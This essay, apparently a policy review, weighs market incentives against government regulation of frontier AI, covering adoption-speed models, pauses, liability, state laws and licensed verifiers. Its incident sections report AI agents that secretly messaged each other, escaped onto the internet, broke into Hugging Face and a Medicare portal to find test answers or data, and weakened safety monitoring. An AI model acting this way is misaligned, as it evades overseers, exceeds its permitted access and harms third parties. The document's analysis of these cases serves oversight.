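Companies in the model adopt the technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order. For example, AI-made disinformation could be profitable for social media companies and disastrous for democracy. A tax tailored to each industry would correct both problems. A simpler rule that kept the technology out of the most dangerous industries until a disaster looked unlikely would do better than no regulation.

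These results give more support to the claim that companies would move too fast than to the claim that a government would choose a better speed. The regulator in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, like the one in Guerreiro and colleagues' model, aims only for what is best for society and knows roughly how much damage each industry could do. Acemoglu and Lensman think it reasonable to assume some such knowledge, since European law already sorts AI systems by risk. They also assume that people learn about the danger as time passes, regardless of how much they use the technology.

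### What people learn by waiting

Fisher and Hanemann treat that last assumption as an empirical question. Someone has to drill to find out whether there is oil off the California coast, but biologists can study the medicinal uses of wild plants without clearing the land. If people can learn only by going ahead, the case for going ahead at least a little is stronger.

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024), a direct reply to Acemoglu and Lensman, people discover AI's harms only by using it, and discover them sooner when more people use it. If they can stop using it, this is a reason to adopt it faster. Suppose the technology in the two-period example had a 20 per cent chance of being harmful. Adopting it would lose 2 on average in the first period, but people would then know whether to continue, and the second period would be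 worth 8. If they cannot stop, Gans finds that an optimist should hold back somewhat, while a pessimist may have reason to try a little more than they otherwise would.

The value of a trial depends on how much use it takes to expose a harm. In the example where people cannot stop, if a trial in 1 per cent of the economy were certain to reveal the danger, running it first would be worth 8.99, almost as much as learning by waiting. Gans instead assumes that the chance of discovering the harm equals the share of the economy that uses the technology. The best trial would then cover 90 per cent of the economy and be worth 8.05, hardly more than adopting the technology everywhere.

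Frontier AI falls between the oil and the plants. A developer can test a model only after training it, so delaying its release may reveal more than delaying its training. Bryan and Teodoridis also cite growing evidence, as of 2024, that more complex models may be easier to understand and to align with users' intentions. If so, limiting the size of models could hold back the knowledge that the limit's supporters were waiting for.

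Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both kinds of learning. They recommend a cap on how much companies may scale up a technology in each period, which regulators would adjust as evidence came in. They think the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and building them taught people a great deal. But a few good years are much weaker evidence about more capable future models. Koh and Sanguanmoo also leave open who should set the cap and how to enforce it, so a critic in Demsetz's tradition would still have many questions.

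Delay can also be useful if researchers spend it making the technology safer. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo, proposed in July 2026 to put off superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) calculates what a shorter delay might achieve. The calculation starts from the group's estimate that the final stretch of development, from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at almost everything, would take 18 months at full speed.

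Gan asks whether a regulator could limit the danger to roughly 1 per cent a month without delaying progress by more than a year, which is about how long a rival would need to catch up. Without new safety knowledge, the final model would be 57 times too dangerous, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. If the company put all its computing power into safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, so the work would need at least 17 of the 30 months available. If safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can meet both limits.

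Nobody has measured how productive safety research is in these terms. The result also depends on what companies do during the delay. In one kind of pause that Gan considers, all the computing power goes to serving customers. Researchers would then learn nothing from the extra time, while existing models kept running and creating some risk. A government that imposed such a pause would accept the drawbacks of waiting without gaining the knowledge that makes waiting worthwhile.

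### What a state could make permanent

Waiting can do permanent damage too. The costs of a policy may be as irreversible as the harms it is meant to prevent, according to an OECD text on cost-benefit analysis. In his Hyperdimensional essay, Ball calls a state monopoly on advanced AI "the ultimate dystopia to avoid" because it would give the government an unprecedented instrument of tyranny and deprive everyone else of the technology's benefits. Ngo has a similar worry about totalitarianism, and Broughel describes a global totalitarian regime as an existential threat in itself.

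One commenter on Tabarrok's post reported the view that the Soviet Union collapsed because it had only 1970s technology, and that a modern dictatorship with AI on everyone's phone could make organised protest impossible. The commenter had seen no detailed argument for this. Another commenter, Wei Dai, called it speculation because nobody is seriously trying to run a planned economy with modern computers. That is a good answer to the idea that better computers would have saved Soviet planning, but it does not address surveillance.

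Wei Dai, who has arguably lived under totalitarianism, supports a pause partly because AI itself could make totalitarianism more likely. That danger would remain if companies were left unregulated, because governments could still build or buy powerful AI. Another commenter noted that keeping governments from doing bad work on AI safety would itself require a law. Fear of a permanent dictatorship is therefore a strong reason to limit what officials may do with AI, but a weaker reason to leave developers unregulated.

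The danger still belongs in the calculation. In the two-period example, waiting beats irreversible adoption by only 1. Adopting now would be better if there were more than a one-in-nine chance that officials would keep the ban after the technology proved safe. It would also be better if there were a 2 per cent chance that the powers needed for the ban would lead to a loss of 60.

Nuclear power shows how a regulator can lock in a choice without becoming a dictatorship. In the 1950s, engineers were working on dozens of reactor types. According to Bryan and Teodoridis, by 1962 the US Atomic Energy Commission was accepting applications only for "proven reactor concepts". Light water reactors became dominant worldwide, although even then experts did not consider them the most promising design for safety or efficiency. Engineers are now returning to some of the alternatives, so the mistake was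 reversible, but correcting it has taken about sixty years.

Even a short delay can cause permanent losses. In the discussion of Tabarrok's post, Matthew Barnett noted that about 0.7 per cent of people die in a normal year. If advanced AI could have saved them, a one-year pause would have to lower the chance of catastrophe by at least 0.7 percentage points to be worthwhile for people alive today. Kokotajlo accepted this test and thought that a pause at the right moment would improve the odds by at least ten points. Barnett, who put the total risk at not much above 10 per cent, doubted that any policy could lower it that far. The test sets a high bar for a pause because it assumes that AI would quickly prevent every death. If AI prevented one in ten, the pause would need to lower the risk by only 0.07 points.

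Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. Everyone alive today will die anyway, so even a high chance of catastrophe may be worth accepting for a much longer life. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and superintelligence would give survivors 1,400. Counting only expected years of life, even a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone would be acceptable, since 3 per cent of 1,400 is 42. But the same calculation would justify killing 97 per cent of people to give the rest 1,400 years each, which hardly anyone would accept.

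Bostrom's calculation also leaves out future generations. A note introducing *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* says that the paper does not examine the best timing for minimising existential risk. The abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), still suggests that in many cases it would be best to reach human-level AI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. During that pause, researchers would have a real system to examine.

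### Pascal's mugging

Broughel warns against letting a tiny probability of a vast loss dominate every decision, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging. Suppose officials value each of 8 billion lives at $10 million. A policy that costs $1 trillion would then be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of extinction by 1 in 80,000. Nobody could measure a change that small, so supporters of almost any policy could claim it, and opponents could just as easily claim that the policy made a permanent world dictatorship more likely by the same amount. Broughel would instead ask for evidence that the danger exists and that the proposed remedy works.

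Advocates of regulation reply that many experts do not think the danger is tiny. Acemoglu and Lensman cite a 2022 survey of AI specialists in which the median estimate of existential risk was about 10 per cent. Gan uses a more recent worked example from the AI Futures Project, in which developing AI at full speed carries a 75 per cent chance that people irreversibly lose control of it. Both figures are far higher than the chance of a house fire, which householders insure against.

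These figures are judgements, and the 75 per cent comes from a group that campaigns for delay. But the evidence has changed since 2023, when Broughel wrote that concrete evidence of existential risk was scarce. Ball says catastrophic misuse is no longer hypothetical, because existing systems might already make devastating cyberattacks possible. Advocates can now base their arguments about misuse, at least, on what AI systems can do.

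Broughel asks for evidence of how much a policy would reduce the danger, as well as evidence that the danger is large, because the policy's benefit depends on that reduction. A policy that lowered a 75 per cent risk by one part in a million would raise the problem of Pascal's mugging again. In Gan's scenario, a period devoted entirely to safety research, followed by development at the normal pace, cuts the risk from 75 per cent to 8 per cent. That reduction would easily justify a year's delay, but it depends on safety research being productive enough and on a regulator being able to make companies do it.

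## How AI firms and governments have performed so far

A regulator that could make companies do safety research would be worth having only if it were competent and companies would not do enough of the research on their own. By late 2026 there was some evidence on both points, because companies and officials had each dealt with AI systems that were dangerous or out of control. In each case one can ask whether anyone noticed the danger, disclosed it, and made sacrifices to address it, and whether the response worked.

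### A model that Anthropic held back

In April 2026 Anthropic announced the model Claude Mythos Preview but chose not to sell it. The programmer Willison (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that the company thought the model was so good at finding security flaws that the software industry needed time to prepare. Anthropic first gave it to selected partners, under a programme named Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their own software. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic also published a 244-page account of the model's abilities, its first for a model it was not selling.

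The people in most danger used other companies' software, and few were Anthropic's customers. Shavell's model predicts that a company will do too little to protect such people, yet Anthropic gave up sales to protect them, though no law required it. It may also have had selfish reasons. The announcement was a striking advertisement, and a company that set off a wave of hacking could expect lawsuits and angry politicians. In any case, the model predicts too little care rather than none, so one expensive precaution doesn't refute it.

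The restriction lasted about nine weeks. On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Repairs have been slow. Infosecurity Magazine reported in November that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 217 flaws marked as fixed on Anthropic's public list, and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. That repair rate, about 4 per cent, understates the benefit if maintainers fixed the worst flaws first. Anthropic does not control how fast they work, but a head start is worth much less if they can't fix the flaws in time.

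### Agents that got out

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the company handled problems with its own agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions. In May, agents in training found a way to leave messages for one another, which the company had not allowed, and then a way onto the internet. An OpenAI team saw signs of both late that month. On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed an internal system. The leaders who handled the crash did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. Staff removed exposed passwords, rebuilt the system and resumed testing, and the agents were back on the internet the day the rebuilding finished.

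Within days the agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that runs a site where developers share models and data, to look for answers to a hacking test. Most already had the answer they needed but carried on because they had misjudged how OpenAI would mark it. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's alarms went off on 19 July, and it admitted responsibility on 21 July.

OpenAI was slow to notice the problem, as 54 days passed between its agents' first unauthorised use of the internet and the alarm. It told the public within two days of understanding what had happened. It then locked away the model mainly responsible, delayed its most advanced training runs and used more computing power for monitoring. Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the agents' behaviour and published their own report. These steps were costly, though OpenAI took them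 only after the agents had damaged another company. It is too early to say how well they have worked. In October OpenAI described two newer cases, reported by ABC News, that it had found itself, in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring.

OpenAI was less forthcoming about incidents that nobody else had discovered. Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar wrote to ask whether there had been other cases like Hugging Face, and OpenAI refused to answer, according to Ryan's account in Fortune (2026). In September the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, found that agents had been posting messages on an obscure German wiki. Days later, Fortune (2026) reported that researchers had traced what seemed to be OpenAI's agents to several more sites. These cases were milder. IT Pro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more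 than first thought* compares the messages to spam and notes that the agents did not hack the sites. Anthropic had to make a similar admission about its own agents, as the headline indicates.

OpenAI said in its defence that it had considered the wiki similar to misbehaviour it had already described, and that the AI community had no clear standard for reporting such things (quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). The lack of a standard explains why a company might not publish every odd result, but not why it would refuse to answer a direct question from legislators. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases, most of them from May and June, so outside pressure seems to have made the company disclose a good deal that it had withheld.

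### Eighty-three days and nine days

One of those cases also tested a government. In June, an agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the safeguards of its public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the aftermath from almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages.

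| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the breach internally by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff read the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office has heard | 92 |

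*Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) reports Anthony Albanese's complaint about OpenAI's delay. The first 54 days are easier to excuse than the next 29. OpenAI found the breach by searching the records of billions of past runs, which takes time, and a less conscientious company might not have looked. But for at least four weeks after that, OpenAI knew about a hole in a government server that other attackers could have used, and did not tell the server's owner. It eventually told the agency that it had found no sign of the agent reading patients' records.

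The government did not do well either. Nothing in the published timeline suggests that Services Australia had noticed the intrusion before OpenAI's email arrived. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where it sat for almost 36 hours. National cyber security officials, the country's AI Safety Institute and the prime minister's office heard about the intrusion nine days after the email. Nine days is far shorter than 83, but the agency had the easier job because OpenAI had told it where to look.

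The state has an advantage on disclosure that the dates don't show, because its internal messages can be made public through parliament. Government staff wrote that they were worried OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. The public knows this unflattering detail because a senator asked for the correspondence and a minister tabled it in parliament. OpenAI decides which of its emails to publish, unless a court or an investigator demands them.

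### What Anthropic told the public about its own speed

Anthropic's August risk report contained a subtler failure. AI systems now do much of the work of developing new AI systems, and if that makes progress much faster, dangerous abilities may arrive before anyone has prepared for them. Anthropic's safety policy therefore includes a warning threshold. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company meets the version in force since July if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra works at METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, but did not work on METR's study of Anthropic.

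In public, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR was allowed to read, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but said they had plausibly crossed the threshold already.

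Anthropic's sentence may have been true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it gave readers little idea of how close the company was. The measurement is rough. METR's main analysis put the pace of improvement after October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, and other reasonable assumptions gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Anthropic could honestly have doubted that it had reached two, but it was wrong to keep most of that doubt for the private version. On 10 November, about three months after the report, the company told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

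Private checking did catch the problem. METR had extensive access from August to October and kept control of its conclusions. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster. This is a respectable reason, because publishing ways to speed up AI research would spread the danger. But a company that only wanted to protect trade secrets would say the same thing, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive counted.

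The terms of such reviews vary, and the company has to agree to them. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined another part of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could veto publication of that review, though it made no redactions. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and METR expected Anthropic to revise the text. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes an updated threshold for automated research among the changes since February, so the company had recently changed the standard it was applying to itself.

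However, Anthropic volunteered some damaging facts. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), it disclosed that its classifiers, the automatic filters that screen for dangerous requests, had an eleven-month gap that it had previously failed to notice. The gap affected its assessment of chemical and biological risks. A company that cared only about its image would have had good reason to leave this out. But for most of a year, neither the company nor any official knew that a safeguard against one of the gravest kinds of misuse had a gap.

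### Officials who can test a model

Zhang doubts that officials understand AI well enough to control its risks. The best evidence against this comes from Britain, where the government set up what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023 and hired technical staff to test advanced models. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the institute describes having two OpenAI models attack its hardest simulated company network. Both took over the network without help in every run they completed, which an earlier OpenAI model had never done. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

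The institute switched off the models' safeguards and had nobody defending the network. It also admitted that a setup mistake had given the models more access at the start than it intended. The result therefore doesn't show that the models could break into any real company. But the institute had built a test hard enough to separate one generation of models from the next, and it reported its own error. As a public body, it could also check OpenAI's decision to give both models the company's highest rating for cyber risk, "Critical", and it reached its own conclusion that the result supported that decision.

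The institute can notice problems, but the government created it without the power to block a release. Both models were already on sale when the institute published these results in December. It may have shared its findings with OpenAI sooner, as testers often do, but the company still decides whether to make a costly change in response.

American federal testing grew out of similar voluntary agreements. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let a government institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examine major models before and after release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. Voluntary testing lets officials learn about the models without giving them much power they could abuse. But they cannot compel a company to take part, and the companies that refuse are likely to be the ones they most need to inspect.

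### What the new laws require

California and New York have gone further than Congress in regulating AI, and the European Union has gone further than either state. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply in full only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

| Law | Timetable | Main duties for frontier developers | Largest fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety plan and follow it; report critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
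| New York, RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025; takes effect in January 2027 | Publish a safety plan; report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025; the Commission can fine since August 2026 | Assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

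The American fines are tiny for the companies that would pay them. At Ball's figure of $800 billion, Anthropic is worth 800,000 times SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million. A fine that small won't persuade a company to adopt a safety measure that costs $500 million. Such a law has to work by making information public, so that customers, investors, employees and courts can react. The European fines are much larger, and a company with $50 billion in revenue could owe $1.5 billion.

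New York's legislature originally passed a stricter bill, which Salib defended. It would have forbidden companies to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of mass harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

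The European Union is also delaying some of its AI rules, though not those for the most capable models. Rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, were due to apply from August 2026. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. A critic could call the delay incompetence, because officials had not finished the technical standards that companies needed to comply, but it also shows a legislature correcting a deadline that would have done little good.

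The summer's incidents show how much these laws leave out. Fortune reported in September that no American law required OpenAI to disclose what its agents had done. SB 53 covers a loss of control over a model only if someone dies or is injured. Otherwise, it applies mainly when a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. An agent that breaks into a health portal and hurts nobody could easily fall outside it. In Europe, according to Fortune, developers must report serious incidents within 15 days and the most severe within two. The Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it a report about the German wiki but would not say when, so the public can't tell whether OpenAI met the deadline.

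### Whether the tools could work

Neel Guha, a legal scholar and computer scientist at Stanford, and ten co-authors foresaw much of this in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), which Zhang cites on whether four popular kinds of regulation are feasible.

California and New York chose to require disclosure, which depends on someone being able to check what companies disclose. California's SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But METR needed eleven weeks of access, private documents and interviews with researchers to establish that "not yet by a factor of 2" meant something like 1.97. A California official with only the public report could not have established this.

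Registration would require developers to tell the government which models they have. Officials would have to decide when an altered model counts as a new one, which is difficult when companies adjust their models constantly. Listing models also doesn't make them safer. Licensing goes further by making companies ask permission, so the agency has to know in advance which models are dangerous and what would make them safe. Guha and colleagues warn that licensing could also protect established companies from competition. Auditing needs agreed standards, which barely exist for AI, and auditors who don't depend on the goodwill of the company they examine. Anthropic's power to redact or veto METR's work is an example of such dependence.

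Guha and colleagues still think governments should require companies to report harmful incidents, as drug makers and airlines do, and should oversee auditors. The events of 2026 strengthen the case for incident reporting. OpenAI said it lacked a standard for reporting. The company already had the information, and Services Australia could have closed the hole in its server weeks earlier. Incident reporting is also relatively easy for officials, because they don't have to predict which model will be dangerous. For the same reason, it would do little about a disaster that comes without smaller incidents first.

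### A dispute over military use

The clearest example of how officials use power over a frontier developer is a contract dispute rather than a case involving safety laws. Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the US Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, on terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused in February 2026.

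The department could have ended the contract and bought from a competitor. Instead, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, declared the company a supply-chain risk. That label is mainly meant to keep out suppliers that a foreign enemy might exploit, and it can force military contractors to stop using a company's products in defence work. Anthropic sued. On 26 March a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, suspended the measures, finding that the government had probably punished the company for criticising it in public. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered a separate case.

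For critics of regulation, this supports Ngo's fear that government control could make AI more dangerous. Officials put pressure on a company because it wanted tighter limits on the use of its models, and an agency that could also withdraw its licence to train them would have had more leverage. Defenders of the department can reply that elected governments, not companies, should decide how the armed forces work. That would justify finding another supplier, but it is a poor justification for treating an American company like a foreign saboteur.

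But the dispute helps the case for leaving AI developers unregulated less than it first appears to. The government used existing procurement and national-security powers, which it would have had even without an AI safety law, and a judge restrained it within a month. The episode is better evidence that any new powers over developers need narrow grounds and quick access to a court, and that officials who buy AI for the military should not decide whether a model is safe.

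### Laws that would shrink liability

Liability is the market's main substitute for regulation, so weakening it for the largest harms would make the market work worse. At least one legislature has considered doing so. Illinois Senate Bill 3444, introduced in 2026, would protect frontier developers from liability when a model contributes to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or to at least $1 billion of property damage. The protection would apply only if the developer did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. Wired reported in April, when the bill was still a proposal, that OpenAI supported it and Anthropic opposed it.

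The effect could be large. In the earlier hypothetical $5 trillion disaster, society loses $3.4 billion compared with the ideal because the company has only $800 billion at stake. If the same company expected to pay nothing and cared only about liability, it would spend nothing on care. The chance of disaster would stay at 1 per cent, so the expected harm would be $50 billion. The loss compared with the ideal would be about $45 billion, roughly thirteen times as much.

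Spending nothing on safety is the worst case. It might well count as reckless, so a company would still do enough to avoid that charge and protect its reputation. Supporters could add that the bill rewards companies for publishing safety reports, but that is a bad trade if the reports are hard to check. The bill also strangely offers the most protection where the harm is greatest, since a company would remain liable under the ordinary rules if it injured 50 people but might not if it injured 5,000.

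A narrower bill, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in Congress in 2025, would protect developers from some claims when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their tools, provided the developers publish details of how their models work. The European Commission withdrew a draft directive that would have made it easier to sue over harm from AI. But Europe's new product liability rules, which cover products sold from 9 December 2026, explicitly include software and no longer let member states cap a producer's total liability. Government failure of this kind is therefore a real possibility, but lawmakers have not all moved in the same direction. Market advocates who rely on liability to discipline companies ought to oppose the Illinois bill as firmly as any supporter of regulation.

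### Thirty years of older policies

AI policy has only a two-year record, so critics of regulation often turn to the longer record of government policy in other areas. In *Government Failure versus Market Failure* (2006), the economist Clifford Winston reviewed about thirty years of research on American policies on competition, price regulation, product information, workplace safety, pollution and public services such as roads. For each policy, he asked whether there had been a serious market failure to begin with, and whether the government had corrected it efficiently. He often found little market failure, or a policy that had made things worse. He concluded that government failure might well cost Americans considerably more than the market failures the policies were meant to correct.

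Anyone who proposes a new agency should have an answer to this evidence. But some of it compares policies with an ideal. Winston faults pollution rules for cleaning the air at a higher cost than taxes or tradable permits would have. That is a good reason to prefer permits, but it doesn't show that people would have been better off with no rules and dirty air.

Very few of his cases resemble the AI risks that most worry advocates of regulation. Economists can measure the effect of a workplace safety rule because thousands of people are hurt at work every year, with and without the rule, but they can't do this for a disaster that has happened once or never. His survey is therefore most informative about policies on common, moderate harms, where companies, customers and courts also learn fastest. It is strong evidence against a broad AI regulator that polices everyday mistakes, but much weaker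 evidence against a narrow one concerned with engineered epidemics. Officials would have similar incentives to please organised interests in both cases, but private companies' incentives would be much worse in the case of epidemics.

### Disasters that did not happen

Neither companies nor governments have yet faced an AI disaster as large as those the argument is about. Nobody died in the Hugging Face or Medicare incidents, and both ended before anyone outside the companies involved had to make a hard decision. A company that delays a training run after a break-in might not abandon its best model when a rival is a month behind. Officials who took nine days to pass on an email might act faster in an emergency, or they might panic.

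Success is also hard to see. If Project Glasswing prevented an attack on a bank, the bank doesn't know it. If a regulator halved the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, the chance of getting through ten years without one would rise from 90 per cent to 95 per cent. Most countries with the regulator and most without it would have the same record, even though the regulator had done a great deal of good. A useless regulator could also take credit for ten years without a catastrophe, and its record would look the same as an effective regulator's.

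Near misses are more informative than disasters because there are more of them, but people learn about them mainly from the organizations that had them. OpenAI has published 19 cases of misbehaving agents. A developer that has published none may have safer agents, or may not have searched billions of old runs for misbehavior. Ranking companies and governments by the incidents they admit would favor companies that don't look for misbehavior and governments that never test the models they allow.

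## Comparing the real alternatives, with numbers

The record so far can't settle whether companies or governments would handle a catastrophe better, so anyone choosing between them has to estimate how each would perform. "The market" and "the state" are too vague for such estimates. Courts that make companies pay damages are part of the state, and an agency that licenses AI models still leaves private companies to build them.

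### Five arrangements

The table lists five arrangements that could exist, in rough order of how much power they give the state.

| Arrangement | What makes a developer take care | Who judges its precautions | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | Fear of paying damages | Courts, after the harm | No company can pay for the largest harms |
| Liability with compulsory insurance | Premiums and an insurer's conditions | Insurers | Insurers may not know which precautions work |
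| Licensed private verifiers | Fear of losing a certificate | Private bodies that hold a government licence | Verifiers go easy on their customers |
| State licensing | Fear of losing a licence | Officials, before training or release | Officials block safe models or approve dangerous ones |
| State monopoly | Government orders | The government itself | Nobody outside can check or stop it |

Under a state monopoly, only the government would train the most capable models. Kokotajlo's suggested United Nations project would be a monopoly shared by many governments. Real policies can combine rows, as California has done by adding disclosure rules to ordinary liability.

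The case for private verifiers starts from doubts about state licensing. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball argues that other groups besides AI companies would lobby a central regulator. Doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies could ask it to protect their work, for example by requiring a licensed professional to review whatever an AI system produces in their field. He also expects Congress to underfund the regulator. He cites the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls on AI chips. It had support from both parties but was short of funds and ran on outdated computers. Ball concedes that the British and American AI safety institutes hired able experts, so his evidence against a central regulator is stronger on lobbying and budgets than on expertise.

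### How licensed verifiers would work

Hadfield and Clark think that legislators can't write technical rules fast enough to keep up with AI, and that companies that write their own rules end up deciding how much risk the public should bear. Under their scheme, the government would decide what outcome it wants, private regulators would compete to find ways of achieving it, and the government would check the results. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which would be one of the regulated companies.

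Their main example is the danger that a model will help terrorists make biological weapons. The government would set a date by which every frontier developer must hire a licensed red-teaming company, which attacks a model to find out what harm people could do with it. A panel of experts would license only companies whose tests justified high confidence that the model was safe in this respect. Developers could then choose a tester by price and efficiency, and switch if they were dissatisfied. No tester could be lenient, because the panel would hold them all to the same standard and withdraw the licence of any that fell short.

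This works best when the government can measure the outcome. If the cars that one private regulator oversees crash too often, officials can see that in the accident figures. But the number of AI-assisted biological attacks may stay at zero for years whether the testers are good or bad. The panel would then have to judge the testers' methods, which is the kind of technical work that Hadfield and Clark think governments do badly.

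Hadfield and Clark also expect the scheme to reduce the government's work, since the government could oversee five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 companies. This advantage disappears at the frontier, where there are only a handful of developers. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge the related problem that two or three developers could not support several competing regulators.

Ball's version is voluntary. A developer that passes a private body's annual audit would be protected from lawsuits over what customers do with its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. He compares AI to electricity, since nobody sues the power company when a customer uses electricity to commit a crime. He adds that only about half the money American courts award in such cases reaches the victims.

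To discourage developers from choosing the most lenient verifier, Ball would have a government commission license the verifiers. If a verifier lost its license, every developer it had certified would lose its legal protection, so a careful developer would have a reason to avoid a lax verifier. But officials might hesitate to revoke a license. With six developers and three verifiers, revoking one could expose two developers to lawsuits when only one had done anything wrong. Ball calls the penalty blunt and wants the commission to use it only for serious misconduct.

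A second weakness comes from the judgment-proof problem. Protection from lawsuits is most valuable to a company with a lot to lose, so Ball's proposal gives small developers, whom liability already deters least, the least reason to submit to audits. For richer companies, the protection would remove some of the incentive liability provides. Ball suggests a variant that protects developers only when the damage is below some limit, such as $500 million. This would keep liability for catastrophes but make certification less attractive.

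Several legislatures have taken up outside checks on AI. Cooley (2026), a law firm, describes Illinois as the first American state to require annual independent audits of frontier developers. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that California's governor signed two bills in September. One sets out how verification organisations can assess AI systems, and the other creates a state register of AI auditors. Fathom, which promotes the verifier model, says Connecticut has authorised a pilot programme. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, reports that Virginia has ordered a study. In Congress, *The Frontier Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would create federally licensed verifiers. California does not expect to certify its verifiers until 2028, so evidence of how well they work may take years.

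### Who pays the verifier

Stout compared verifiers to credit-rating agencies because both depend on payments from the companies they judge. A verifier that wants to keep a customer has a reason to be lenient.

An investigator can depend on a company's money even when it charges the company no fee. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reports that METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in used $400,000 worth of AI processing, which OpenAI paid for. METR was not selling OpenAI a certificate, and it published its findings. But an investigator that needs this much of a company's own product would struggle to work without the company's cooperation.

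Hadfield and Clark also treat the rating agencies as a warning, but they attribute the failure to a law that shielded the agencies from liability for their mistakes and to the lack of formal government supervision. If they are right, good supervision could make private verifiers reliable. If Stout is right that the payments are the problem, officials could collect the fees and assign a verifier to each developer. But developers could not then switch verifiers, and the scheme would lose the competition that is supposed to make verifiers cheaper and more inventive.

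Hadfield and Clark also use Boeing's 737 MAX to warn that private verification still needs a state that pays for supervision. Two of the planes crashed after the US aviation regulator had left much of the safety certification to Boeing. Government inspectors had reported before the crashes that the regulator's oversight was inadequate.

This supports Stout's other objection, that verifiers would need the state's backing, so the scheme rearranges state oversight without replacing it. Supporters largely agree. Fathom lists compulsory standards, liability rules and licenses for verifiers among what only a government can provide. Stout's point is a good answer to anyone who proposes verifiers as a way to avoid relying on the state, but it doesn't show that verifiers would do worse than state licensing, which relies on the state even more.

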